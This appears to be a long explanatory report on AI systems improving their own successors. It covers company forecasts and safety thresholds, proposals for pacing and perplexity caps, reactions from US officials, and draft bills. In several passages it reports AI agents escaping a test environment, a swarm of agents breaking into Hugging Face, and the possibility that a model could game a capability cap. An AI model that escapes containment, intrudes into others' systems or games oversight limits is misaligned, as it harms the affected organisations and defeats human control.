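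Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a public letter in July 2025 that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, and that superintelligence was now in sight. He wanted to give everyone a personal superintelligence to use for their own purposes. He gave no date and proposed no test, so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong. A month before the letter, Meta had paid about $15 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new superintelligence lab.

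OpenAI set much more specific goals. In October 2025 Altman said the company wanted an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he said it might fail completely. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the first goal on time. "Intern" is a loose standard because interns vary a great deal, and OpenAI judged the result itself. The second goal is far harder because a researcher chooses problems and checks answers largely without the supervision an intern gets.

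OpenAI paired these goals with calls for caution. In November 2025, Altman argued that governments and leading developers would need to coordinate to manage self-improving systems (Business Today, 2025). In a blog post the next month, the company said recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*.

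Also in December 2025, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told the Guardian that people would have to decide between 2027 and 2030 whether to let AI systems train their own successors. He thought this might be the most important decision they would face about AI. But there may never be a single decision. Anthropic's engineers first copied short pieces of code from a chatbot, then let agents edit whole files, and then let agents hand hours of work to other agents. Each step modestly extended the last, and a company could reach full automation the same way.

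### Self-improvement in company safety rules

AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the abilities they consider dangerous and say what they will do when a model acquires them. By 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all put AI research on the list, alongside abilities such as helping to make biological weapons. Their documents are called the Responsible Scaling Policy, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Safety Framework. The companies revise them often, and these are the thresholds in the 2025 versions:

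| Company and level | Threshold | What crossing it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower | AI can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Stronger security, and a written case that Anthropic has dealt with the most immediate risks of misaligned AI |
| Anthropic, upper | AI progress fits two years at the 2018–2024 average rate into one | Security able to resist theft by states, and probably another written case |
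| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or new generations of models take a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, lower | Use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security |
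| Google DeepMind, upper | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Stronger security still |

Most of the required responses are security measures, because anyone who steals such a model could use it to do the work of a research staff. These measures don't limit how the company that owns the model uses it to build more capable ones. OpenAI's upper level is the only one in the table that requires a halt.

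The upper levels are also set at very different speeds of progress. Anthropic's requires progress to become twice as fast, while the measurable version of OpenAI's requires it to be five times as fast for several months. In the growth model that Chan and colleagues published in September 2026, progress takes about 15 months to become five times as fast and less than two more to become ten times as fast. A company that waited for several months of fivefold progress would therefore confirm that it had reached the level only after progress had sped up much further. OpenAI's other test, a superhuman research scientist, could give earlier notice, but only if someone recognised that an AI system had met it.

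In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin also reports that in late November Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, which sounds much like the company's own lower threshold.

Who makes these judgements matters because a company that says a threshold has been crossed takes on burdens that its rivals may avoid. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, assess its models and safety practices. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That is close to Anthropic's upper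 threshold in 2025 and well below OpenAI's fivefold threshold, although METR may not have measured quite the same thing.

### Jack Clark's 60%

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave the most precise forecast of any company leader. In *Automating AI Research*, an issue of his newsletter, he put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He called this a reluctant view and said it came mainly from public information, not from what he knew inside Anthropic. He did not expect such research in 2026, but he thought somebody might show a small model training its successor from start to finish within a year or two. He thought this would be harder with leading models, which cost far more and need the work of many more people.

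Clark divided the work of building AI into engineering and research. He thought AI could already automate much of the engineering, and perhaps all of it. Research was the harder question, because he did not think AI could yet produce radical new ideas. But he argued that the field seldom needs them. Ideas like the Transformer come years apart, and researchers mostly enlarge some part of a working system, fix what breaks and repeat. An uncreative AI could therefore still advance the field, though more slowly than one with original ideas.

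Clark also gave evidence against his own view. In 2016, AlphaGo played Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, a move no expert would have expected. Ten years later, people still used it as the standard example of machine creativity. Clark thought the lack of a more impressive example was a weak sign that such insight comes slowly. Mathematical results in the following months have made that sign weaker, although mathematics is a field in which a computer can check the answer.

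The 60% forecast refers to a system that could plausibly build its successor by itself, so the forecast could come true even if every company kept people in charge. It also does not imply an intelligence explosion, because fully automated research would not necessarily keep accelerating.

Clark worried most that errors would accumulate. If a method for aligning AI is 99.9% accurate and each generation builds on the last, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. These figures come from multiplying 0.999 by itself once per generation, so they hold only if nobody corrects any errors. Companies would presumably test each generation, so the real rate depends on how many faults the tests miss. Testers may miss a great many if the model is better at research than they are.

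### Anthropic's three futures

Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro made a more cautious version of this case for Anthropic in the June 2026 article *When AI builds itself*. The article defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. The article combines public tests with internal figures on how much work AI already does at Anthropic, then describes three possible futures.

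In the first scenario, progress stalls. More computing power and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case further progress would need a new idea on the scale of the Transformer. Progress could also run into physical limits, such as a shortage of chips or electricity. Anthropic expected large changes even then, because most of the economy has yet to absorb today's AI. It thought a stall was unlikely because every ability it could measure was still improving along the same curve. That is reasonable evidence about the near future, but a curve can flatten within a year without showing any sign of it today.

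In the second future, AI does most of the work of AI research while people choose the directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic thought the evidence pointed to this future, but expected people to become the bottleneck. This had already happened at the company, where engineers could not review code fast enough once AI wrote most of it.

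In the third, AI systems build their successors themselves, and people move to overseeing and checking a growing virtual laboratory. The pace would then depend entirely on the supply of computing power and on how fast the systems found better algorithms. Anthropic was least certain about what would happen to alignment. The systems might be good enough researchers to solve the problem, and wise enough to stop if they could not. Or the occasional misbehaviour of today's models might grow with each generation until people lost control. Anthropic also admitted that people might be unable to build tools to tell which was happening.

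These futures differ mainly in how much of the work people still do, so the third could either become an intelligence explosion or settle at a high but steady speed. Even in an explosion, Anthropic expected ordinary life to change more slowly than the laboratory, because more intelligence cannot make elections come sooner or shorten the decades it takes to learn a drug's long-term effects.

One objection is that humans still choose what to study, and that this is the part that matters. Anthropic replied, much as Clark had, that most progress is incremental and that AI now does incremental work well. It added that even if AI never acquires good judgement, people who spend their time only on setting direction can steer far more research than before. This second point supports the second future but not the third, in which the AI would have to supply the judgement itself.

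OpenAI's leaders have said they are aiming for something like the second future. In a June 2026 blog post, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, according to *Sam Altman Said Automating Everything Will Be ‘Dangerous’* (2026). They expected people to keep setting directions and applying judgement. An automated researcher fits that aim only if people still direct it, but a company in a close race would save time by letting it direct itself.

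Anthropic's article also said that the company "expect[ed]" to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers did the same and there were a reliable way to verify that they had stopped. This commits the company to very little, because no such verification system exists. Anthropic itself explained that one would be hard to build, since training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. It thought a pause by only one company would achieve much less, since it would mostly change who was in front. OpenAI's *Our principles* is similarly open-ended, saying that the company expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

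### The same words for different things

In June, Anthropic wrote that it had not reached recursive self-improvement. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the process was "starting to happen" across the industry, including at Anthropic. These statements do not necessarily conflict, because the June article reserved the term for AI that builds the next generation by itself, while Amodei used it for AI's growing ability to help. In November he made a similar distinction when he wrote of preventing "full" recursive self-improvement. He also thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

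Even "full" has more than one meaning. Axios uses it for AI that can repeatedly help build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. A laboratory where one manager spent an hour a week approving the AI's plans would meet that description but not Anthropic's, so whether a law against full self-improvement covered the laboratory would depend on which definition the law used.

"Singularity" is an even looser term. Altman said on a podcast in 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, had been saying the same since January. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, said the world was only in its "foothills". Amodei prefers the term "the AI exponential". Altman perhaps means the early part of a steep curve. He evidently does not mean the point after which Vernor Vinge said the future becomes unpredictable, because he gives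 dated forecasts for the years ahead.

An article from the University of Sydney objected that Altman's systems do not fit the term "singularity", which requires machines that exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve themselves. It noted that a language model's internal settings are fixed by the time anyone uses it. This is a good objection to the idea that a chatbot could get smarter overnight, but it does not apply to the loop that Amodei and Clark describe, in which a finished model helps to build a different and better one.

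Leaders also use "superintelligence" to mean several things. Altman wrote in 2025 that ChatGPT was "in some big sense" already more powerful than any human who had ever lived, apparently because so many people rely on it. Zuckerberg uses the word for a personal assistant. When OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence in 2026, it meant systems that might be too advanced for people to control.

### A speed limit or a ceiling

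In his September essay, Amodei went from describing the loop to trying to slow it, citing the recent acceleration and the incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as staff, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. Amodei said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. He compared studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought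 an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk, because today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from.

In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits on AI models, with perplexity as one of the measures (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible score. Developers would commit not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet an agreed milestone.

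Pachocki also published OpenAI's own perplexity figures for 13 models, tested on the company's own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that publishing them helps competitors but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Assuming natural logarithms, the annual fall in perplexity itself went from about 2% to about 14%.

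On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made this company policy. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading developer should be willing to say the same. They wanted limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's, which could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

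They wrote that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). On this view, solving the usual worry about AI with the wrong goals would not be enough to justify an unlimited intelligence explosion. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to a developer that did not. OpenAI's most concrete evidence of good faith was that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment.

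Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on the same day. He asked for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and broader measures to pace the most advanced AI. The speed limit would make developers wait before using each new leading model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. It also delayed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety work was not ready.

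Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought a 14-day wait so inadequate that it left him almost speechless. He assumed that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, would follow once self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The previous model could keep doing research during each wait, so the true delay would be shorter than either total.

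A fixed wait has more effect as the loop gets faster, which this sum doesn't show. If a new generation takes six months, a 14-day wait adds little. If AI could produce one every week, the wait would triple the interval. However fast AI became, a 14-day wait would allow at most about 26 generations a year in which each model helps to build the next, and a 90-day wait about four. The rule would therefore do little to slow today's pace, but it would prevent the most extreme kind of FOOM at any company that obeyed it.

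OpenAI's limits would work differently. A waiting period slows progress but sets no stopping point, while a cap on perplexity stops one kind of progress at a fixed level and doesn't slow anything before then. That may be why Kaplan's reply to Pachocki on 4 December was only partly favourable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that given the uncertainties about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". A year earlier he had described it as a choice still to be made. He published Anthropic's own curve in return and offered to work on shared measures, but thought perplexity had serious drawbacks as a basis for limits.

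Perplexity depends only on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and learns from the results. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic is concerned that a cap would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the waiting time to invent better training methods.

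In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate this gap from models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as at the frontier, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If that holds for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress. It would probably slow progress by less than that, because companies would move staff and chips to work the cap didn't cover.

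The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, reached a similar verdict. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) considered a perplexity limit better than nothing but worse than other proposals, partly because a developer could game it. They gave the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was.

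All these proposals are called "pacing", and Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that nobody knew what the term meant. Amodei says it does not mean a halt to AI development, which he considers both infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replied for the AI Futures Project that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China.

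Amodei and Lifland both want to stay ahead of China if no agreement is possible. They differ mainly over how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. If a year or two of extra work would be enough, as Amodei hopes, the American lead might cover most of that time. Lifland's group thinks it would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has, so a slowdown in one country could not provide enough time.

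## Which government officials took up the language, and what did they do with it?

Amodei and Lifland both want the US government to slow AI research. By late 2026, quite a few officials were using the vocabulary of the intelligence explosion, but it is harder to tell how much of the argument they had absorbed. For some, the evidence is a recording or a signed text, while for others it is a press report, or only a resemblance between a policy and an essay published a few months earlier.

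### The vice president and AI 2027

In May 2025, JD Vance recorded an interview with Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, at the US embassy in Rome. The interview, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, was mostly about immigration, trade and religion. Near the end, Douthat asked whether AI would bring an economic revolution during the administration. He also asked how much Vance worried about the technology, since the podcast's last guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of AI 2027, had been prophesying imminent doom. Douthat had introduced Kokotajlo as "herald of the apocalypse".

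Vance began reassuringly, saying he expected a relatively slow pace of change. He said there were more bank tellers now than when the cash machine arrived, and thought truck drivers might end up with better hours and higher wages. He worried mostly about harms outside the economy. He thought teenagers might come to prefer chatbots to people, cybersecurity might vanish, and AI might cause trouble in space that crippled communications. He then said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", though he had not listened to the podcast.

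He did not name Kokotajlo or AI 2027, but the order of Douthat's guests leaves little doubt about which paper he meant. It is much less clear what he took from it. He did not mention automated research or a feedback loop, and slow change is hard to reconcile with a story in which superintelligence arrives in 2027.

Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. If America paused and China did not, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He added that the American government was not equipped to give full moral leadership on AI but the Catholic Church was. He said he prayed that Pope Leo XIV, whom he had met that day, would recognise the challenge.

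Readers of AI 2027 disagreed about this answer. Some thought the scenario had plainly failed, because the official best placed to act on it saw a pause mainly as a gift to China. Others were impressed that a vice president would treat a pause as conceivable. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #117*, an issue of his newsletter, read the answer as an opening bid, with Vance open to a possible pause if it were necessary and China joined in. That reading is generous, since Vance never said so. Vance's reasoning is close to that of the committee in AI 2027's race ending, whether or not he had it in mind.

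The pope's first encyclical, in May 2026, warned against unbridled advances in AI and urged restraint, and Vance said that what he had read of it sounded "very profound", according to an NBC News report quoted by Political Wire (2026). A month later, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) still found it unclear how Vance's views might translate into policy, so the documented result of his reading AI 2027 is a remark in an interview.

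### A Manhattan Project for AGI

"Situational Awareness" also had a famous reader who held no office, Ivanka Trump, who recommended it in a post weeks before her father won the presidential election. Fortune (2025) cited her praise as a sign of how widely the essays had spread. There is no good public evidence that she changed Donald Trump's mind about AI or even discussed the essays with him, though some forum commenters guessed that her post mattered more than any official report because he values personal loyalty so highly.

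The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made 32 recommendations in its annual report of 19 November 2024. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the first was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission used "AGI" to mean systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". Most writers on the intelligence explosion would call that superintelligence, or something close to it.

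Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, reported for Reuters that the commission stressed partnerships between government and business but gave no specific investment strategies. They also quoted the reasoning behind the plan, that countries first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the global balance. This argument would apply to any fast-changing technology, including steam engines, and does not depend on AI improving itself.

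Aschenbrenner may have influenced the recommendation, but the only evidence is that five months earlier he had predicted a government AGI project and compared it to the one that built the atomic bomb. Many Americans who wanted a crash programme would think of the Manhattan Project first. The recommendation also lacks his argument that a long lead over China would allow time for safety. Critics complained that the commission had offered very little evidence for so drastic a step.

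### Sacks's rebuttal

In 2025 the White House's leading voice on AI was David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. On 9 August he argued on X that events had refuted the idea of a rapid takeoff, in a post that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted with approval. "Doomer narratives", he wrote, had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, pull far ahead of the others and soon become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, the leading models scored about the same on tests. Companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought should be impossible during a rapid takeoff. Models were also specialising, with different strengths in coding, mathematics and personality.

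Sacks called the current situation "Goldilocks", with five major American companies competing vigorously and no single one in control. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes his caveat that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

His evidence counts against the old FOOM picture, in which one project suddenly pulls away from the rest, but it is a poor test of the two texts that had brought the idea to Washington. Both put the decisive steps in 2027 or later, so a takeoff by August 2025 was not part of either forecast. He also confuses how fast AI improves with how evenly the improvement is spread, which Hanson had insisted in 2008 were separate questions. If five companies automated their research at about the same time, all five could speed up enormously and still keep overtaking one another.

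In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Sacks called pessimism about AI a "self-inflicted injury" that could make America lose the race, Fortune (2026) reported. Surveys find that Americans are more pessimistic about AI than people in most other countries. These findings are relevant to the politics of AI, but they have no bearing on whether the pessimists are right about takeoff.

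### When "super intelligence" came to mean AI

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that artificial intelligence was now "officially called super intelligence". In *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, Borenstein (2026) reports that Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it and mocked people who say AI will kill everyone, comparing them to people who warn about climate change. In *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, Stan (2026) reports that official US documents would use the new name. Trump justified the change by saying that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

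Trump also said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He had just given the name "superintelligence" to all AI, so he may have meant only that the country with the best AI will come out on top. Nick Bostrom would have meant that whoever built superintelligence first would gain a decisive advantage. Trump's remark is therefore almost no evidence that he believes in an intelligence explosion. For the same reason, counting how often US documents mention superintelligence will no longer be a useful measure of official interest in that idea.

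Less than an hour before Trump spoke, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for conditions that would allow "the responsible pacing of AI". The AI companies had used the same vocabulary in their own recent appeals, and Altman and Amodei were due to address the Security Council the next day. Henry Hoffmann, chair of computer science at the University of Chicago, told Borenstein that neither Guterres's framing nor Trump's was useful. He said Guterres, who had also warned of killer robots, was turning the subject into a science-fiction film, while Trump was making it a non-issue. Hoffmann thought the interesting debate was about which mechanisms provide control.

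That same week, after a three-day summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House used the new name, announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Chinese State Council's statement is almost identical but calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue"; ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the American term, but the Chinese statement does not support that claim. Neither passage mentions AI that does AI research. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun.

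European officials have said more about timing than about feedback loops. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, recalled that when the EU negotiated its current budget, officials thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year", she said, in remarks quoted in *AI #117*. Mowshowitz asked what she planned to do about it, and could find little beyond a more flexible budget. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI does list self-improvement, and AI that creates or improves other AI by itself, among the ways people might lose control.

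### Bills on AI that builds AI

Members of Congress moved from speeches on the subject to draft legislation during the summer and autumn of 2026. Their four proposals differ greatly in how much they would require of companies.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Closest reference to self-improvement | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Whitesides (Democrat), Harrigan (Republican) | AI that does research on AI by itself | Disclosure as a condition of federal testing agreements |
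| AI Incident Reporting Act | Moran (Republican) | Sponsor's case for the bill mentions AI speeding up its own development | Companies report serious incidents within seven days |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | AI able to modify its own functions | Ban on superintelligence, and a pause on the most advanced AI until new rules exist |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Khanna (Democrat) | Models that recursively self-improve | Ban until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves |

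The monitoring bill is the most modest and the most precise. George Whitesides of California sponsored it, and Pat Harrigan of North Carolina joined as co-sponsor on 27 August 2026, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests new models before companies deploy them, under agreements with the developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would let the institute's director sign such an agreement only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much AI had helped to build the model. The developer could provide a figure it already kept for its own use, an estimate of how much the AI did without human review, and an explanation of that estimate. The tests would also have to measure whether the model can do AI research on its own.

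This is close to the reporting that Chan and colleagues recommended a month later, but it has a large gap because the prohibition applies to the director of NIST, not to the companies. A developer that signs no agreement would have no obligations to the government, and one that dislikes disclosure would have a new reason not to sign. The bill also leaves out the figures on algorithmic progress and company spending that Chan and colleagues wanted for estimating returns to research (r).

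The bill's disclosures may also come too late. In its announcement, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Rep. George Whitesides' office complained that the public does not always see the most advanced systems inside the companies. Yet the bill ties disclosures to tests before deployment. If "deployment" means release to customers, a company could use a model for months to build the next one before the disclosures were due.

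Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas proposed a different kind of reporting. His bill would make developers tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. His office's announcement, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, justifies this partly by describing AI systems as "accelerating their own development". Companies would have seven days to report certain incidents after discovering them. In the most serious cases, the department would then have 48 hours to inform Congress, according to PYMNTS, a business news site citing Reuters. The law would cover a model that tried to evade oversight, but it could easily miss AI speeding up AI research if nothing went wrong.

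Another Republican, Senator Jim Banks, wrote to federal agencies asking them to evaluate AI that can improve itself without human oversight, though he wanted the testing to be voluntary. This account of the letter comes second-hand from LeoDex's *Senator Banks urges Trump administration to evaluate autonomous AI systems*.

The two bans go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently prohibit superintelligence, which their bill defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill would also ban systems with what it calls precursor characteristics, such as the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify their own functions. Read literally, the last characteristic could cover an ordinary coding agent that writes itself a new tool. Some violations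 could bring up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, notes that employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

Ro Khanna's proposal is the one that uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" itself. It would ban models that recursively self-improve, or that change their own core goals or shutdown controls, until safeguards exist and a new agency approves. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, relied on a summary Khanna gave CNBC, so the bill may define the phrase more carefully. It needs to, because the ban would immediately apply to every leading company if the phrase is read broadly, and might not yet apply to any model if it covers only "full" self-improvement.

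### What did reading these texts change?

In explaining their bills, lawmakers cite company staff, recent accidents and safety organisations. Whitesides's office wrote that the monitoring bill responds directly to "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. The office also cited an AI system that had broken out of a test the month before and compromised another organisation's systems without any federal agency knowing. Sanders argued that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them carry on.

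Khanna said he had talked to groups including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. So there is a documented link between the old FOOM debates and a proposed federal law, through conversations with an advocacy group rather than through "Situational Awareness" or AI 2027. It is plausible that those two texts also helped, perhaps by making congressional staff more willing to listen when the incidents began, but nobody has shown it.

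A common criticism is that officials adopted the idea of a race with China from these texts but dropped the warning. Vance's answer on pausing, the commission's recommendation and Trump's speech all fit that description. Some critics of Aschenbrenner went further and argued that telling his story helps make it come true. In their view, officials who treat a technology as a matter of national survival find it much harder to treat it as a danger to everyone, and the same thing happened with other great threats in the twentieth century.

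The criticism fits some texts better than others. Aschenbrenner argued openly that the United States must win, so an official who came away wanting a race had largely understood him. In AI 2027, the race kills almost everyone, so a reader who remembers only the Chinese rival has missed the outcome. But American officials had seen new technology as a contest with China for about a decade before either text appeared, so the essays probably extended that view to a new subject more than they created it.

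Some officials who took up the language sought international agreements rather than a race. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called in September 2026 for an agreement with Beijing on basic inspections and safety standards. His bill would pair enforceable agreements with export controls, and the Sanders–Casar bill would require the government to seek international agreements to ban superintelligence. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without such an agreement. Vance had raised a similar concern in Rome sixteen months earlier, asking whether China would stop if America did. Washington and Beijing now have a forum where they could discuss that question.

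## Would automated AI research keep speeding up or run into limits?

The laws and agreements proposed in 2026 would restrict AI that builds better AI because the process might keep speeding up. It might instead slow down by itself, if AI labour doesn't grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists have a simple model for weighing these two effects, and most of the technical dispute is about which numbers to use in it and the obstacles it leaves out.

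### The growth condition

The economist Charles Jones published the original model in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from it in their analysis of AI. It is usually written like this:

g = a × R^λ × S^(−β)

- S is software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work a company gets from each chip.
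- g is the growth rate of S.
- R is research input, the total effort that goes into improving the software.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling R doubles the growth rate. It is usually lower, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling R raises the growth rate by 52%.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, doubling S lowers the growth rate by 29% unless research input rises.
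- a is a constant that sets the starting speed.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Doubling S doubles the number of automated researchers those chips can run, so R rises in proportion to S. Replacing R with S in the formula makes g proportional to S^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1.

These two cases have the same λ but different values of r:

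| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| Change in growth rate after each doubling of S | 7% faster | 16% slower |
| Time needed for the next doubling | 7% less | 20% more |
| Time for ten doublings, if the first takes six months | 3.7 years | 12.7 years |

At a constant speed, ten doublings would take five years and make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. With r at 1.2, growth accelerates, but after ten doublings it is only twice as fast as at the start. The pace also depends on λ. Chan and colleagues' averages imply an r of about 1.4, and each doubling takes 24% less time than the last. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, each would take only 11% less time. Neither case in the table includes the initial jump in research labour, which could make the first doubling much quicker.

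### Where the estimates of r come from

Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ and β separately. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, research input must have risen just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. If efficiency doubled twice in the time research input took to double once, r would be 2.

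Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model included chip design, spending on computing power and partial automation as well as the software loop, which could either accelerate or fade. He expected takeoff to last about three years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5 years, according to a summary in *The AI explosion might never happen*, a discussion on LessWrong.

In 2025 Davidson turned to software alone. In a paper for Forethought, he and Daniel Eth compared how quickly software had become more efficient with how quickly research inputs had grown, and put r between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden (2025) settled on 1.2 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Both papers draw heavily on work by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, so they are not independent evidence.

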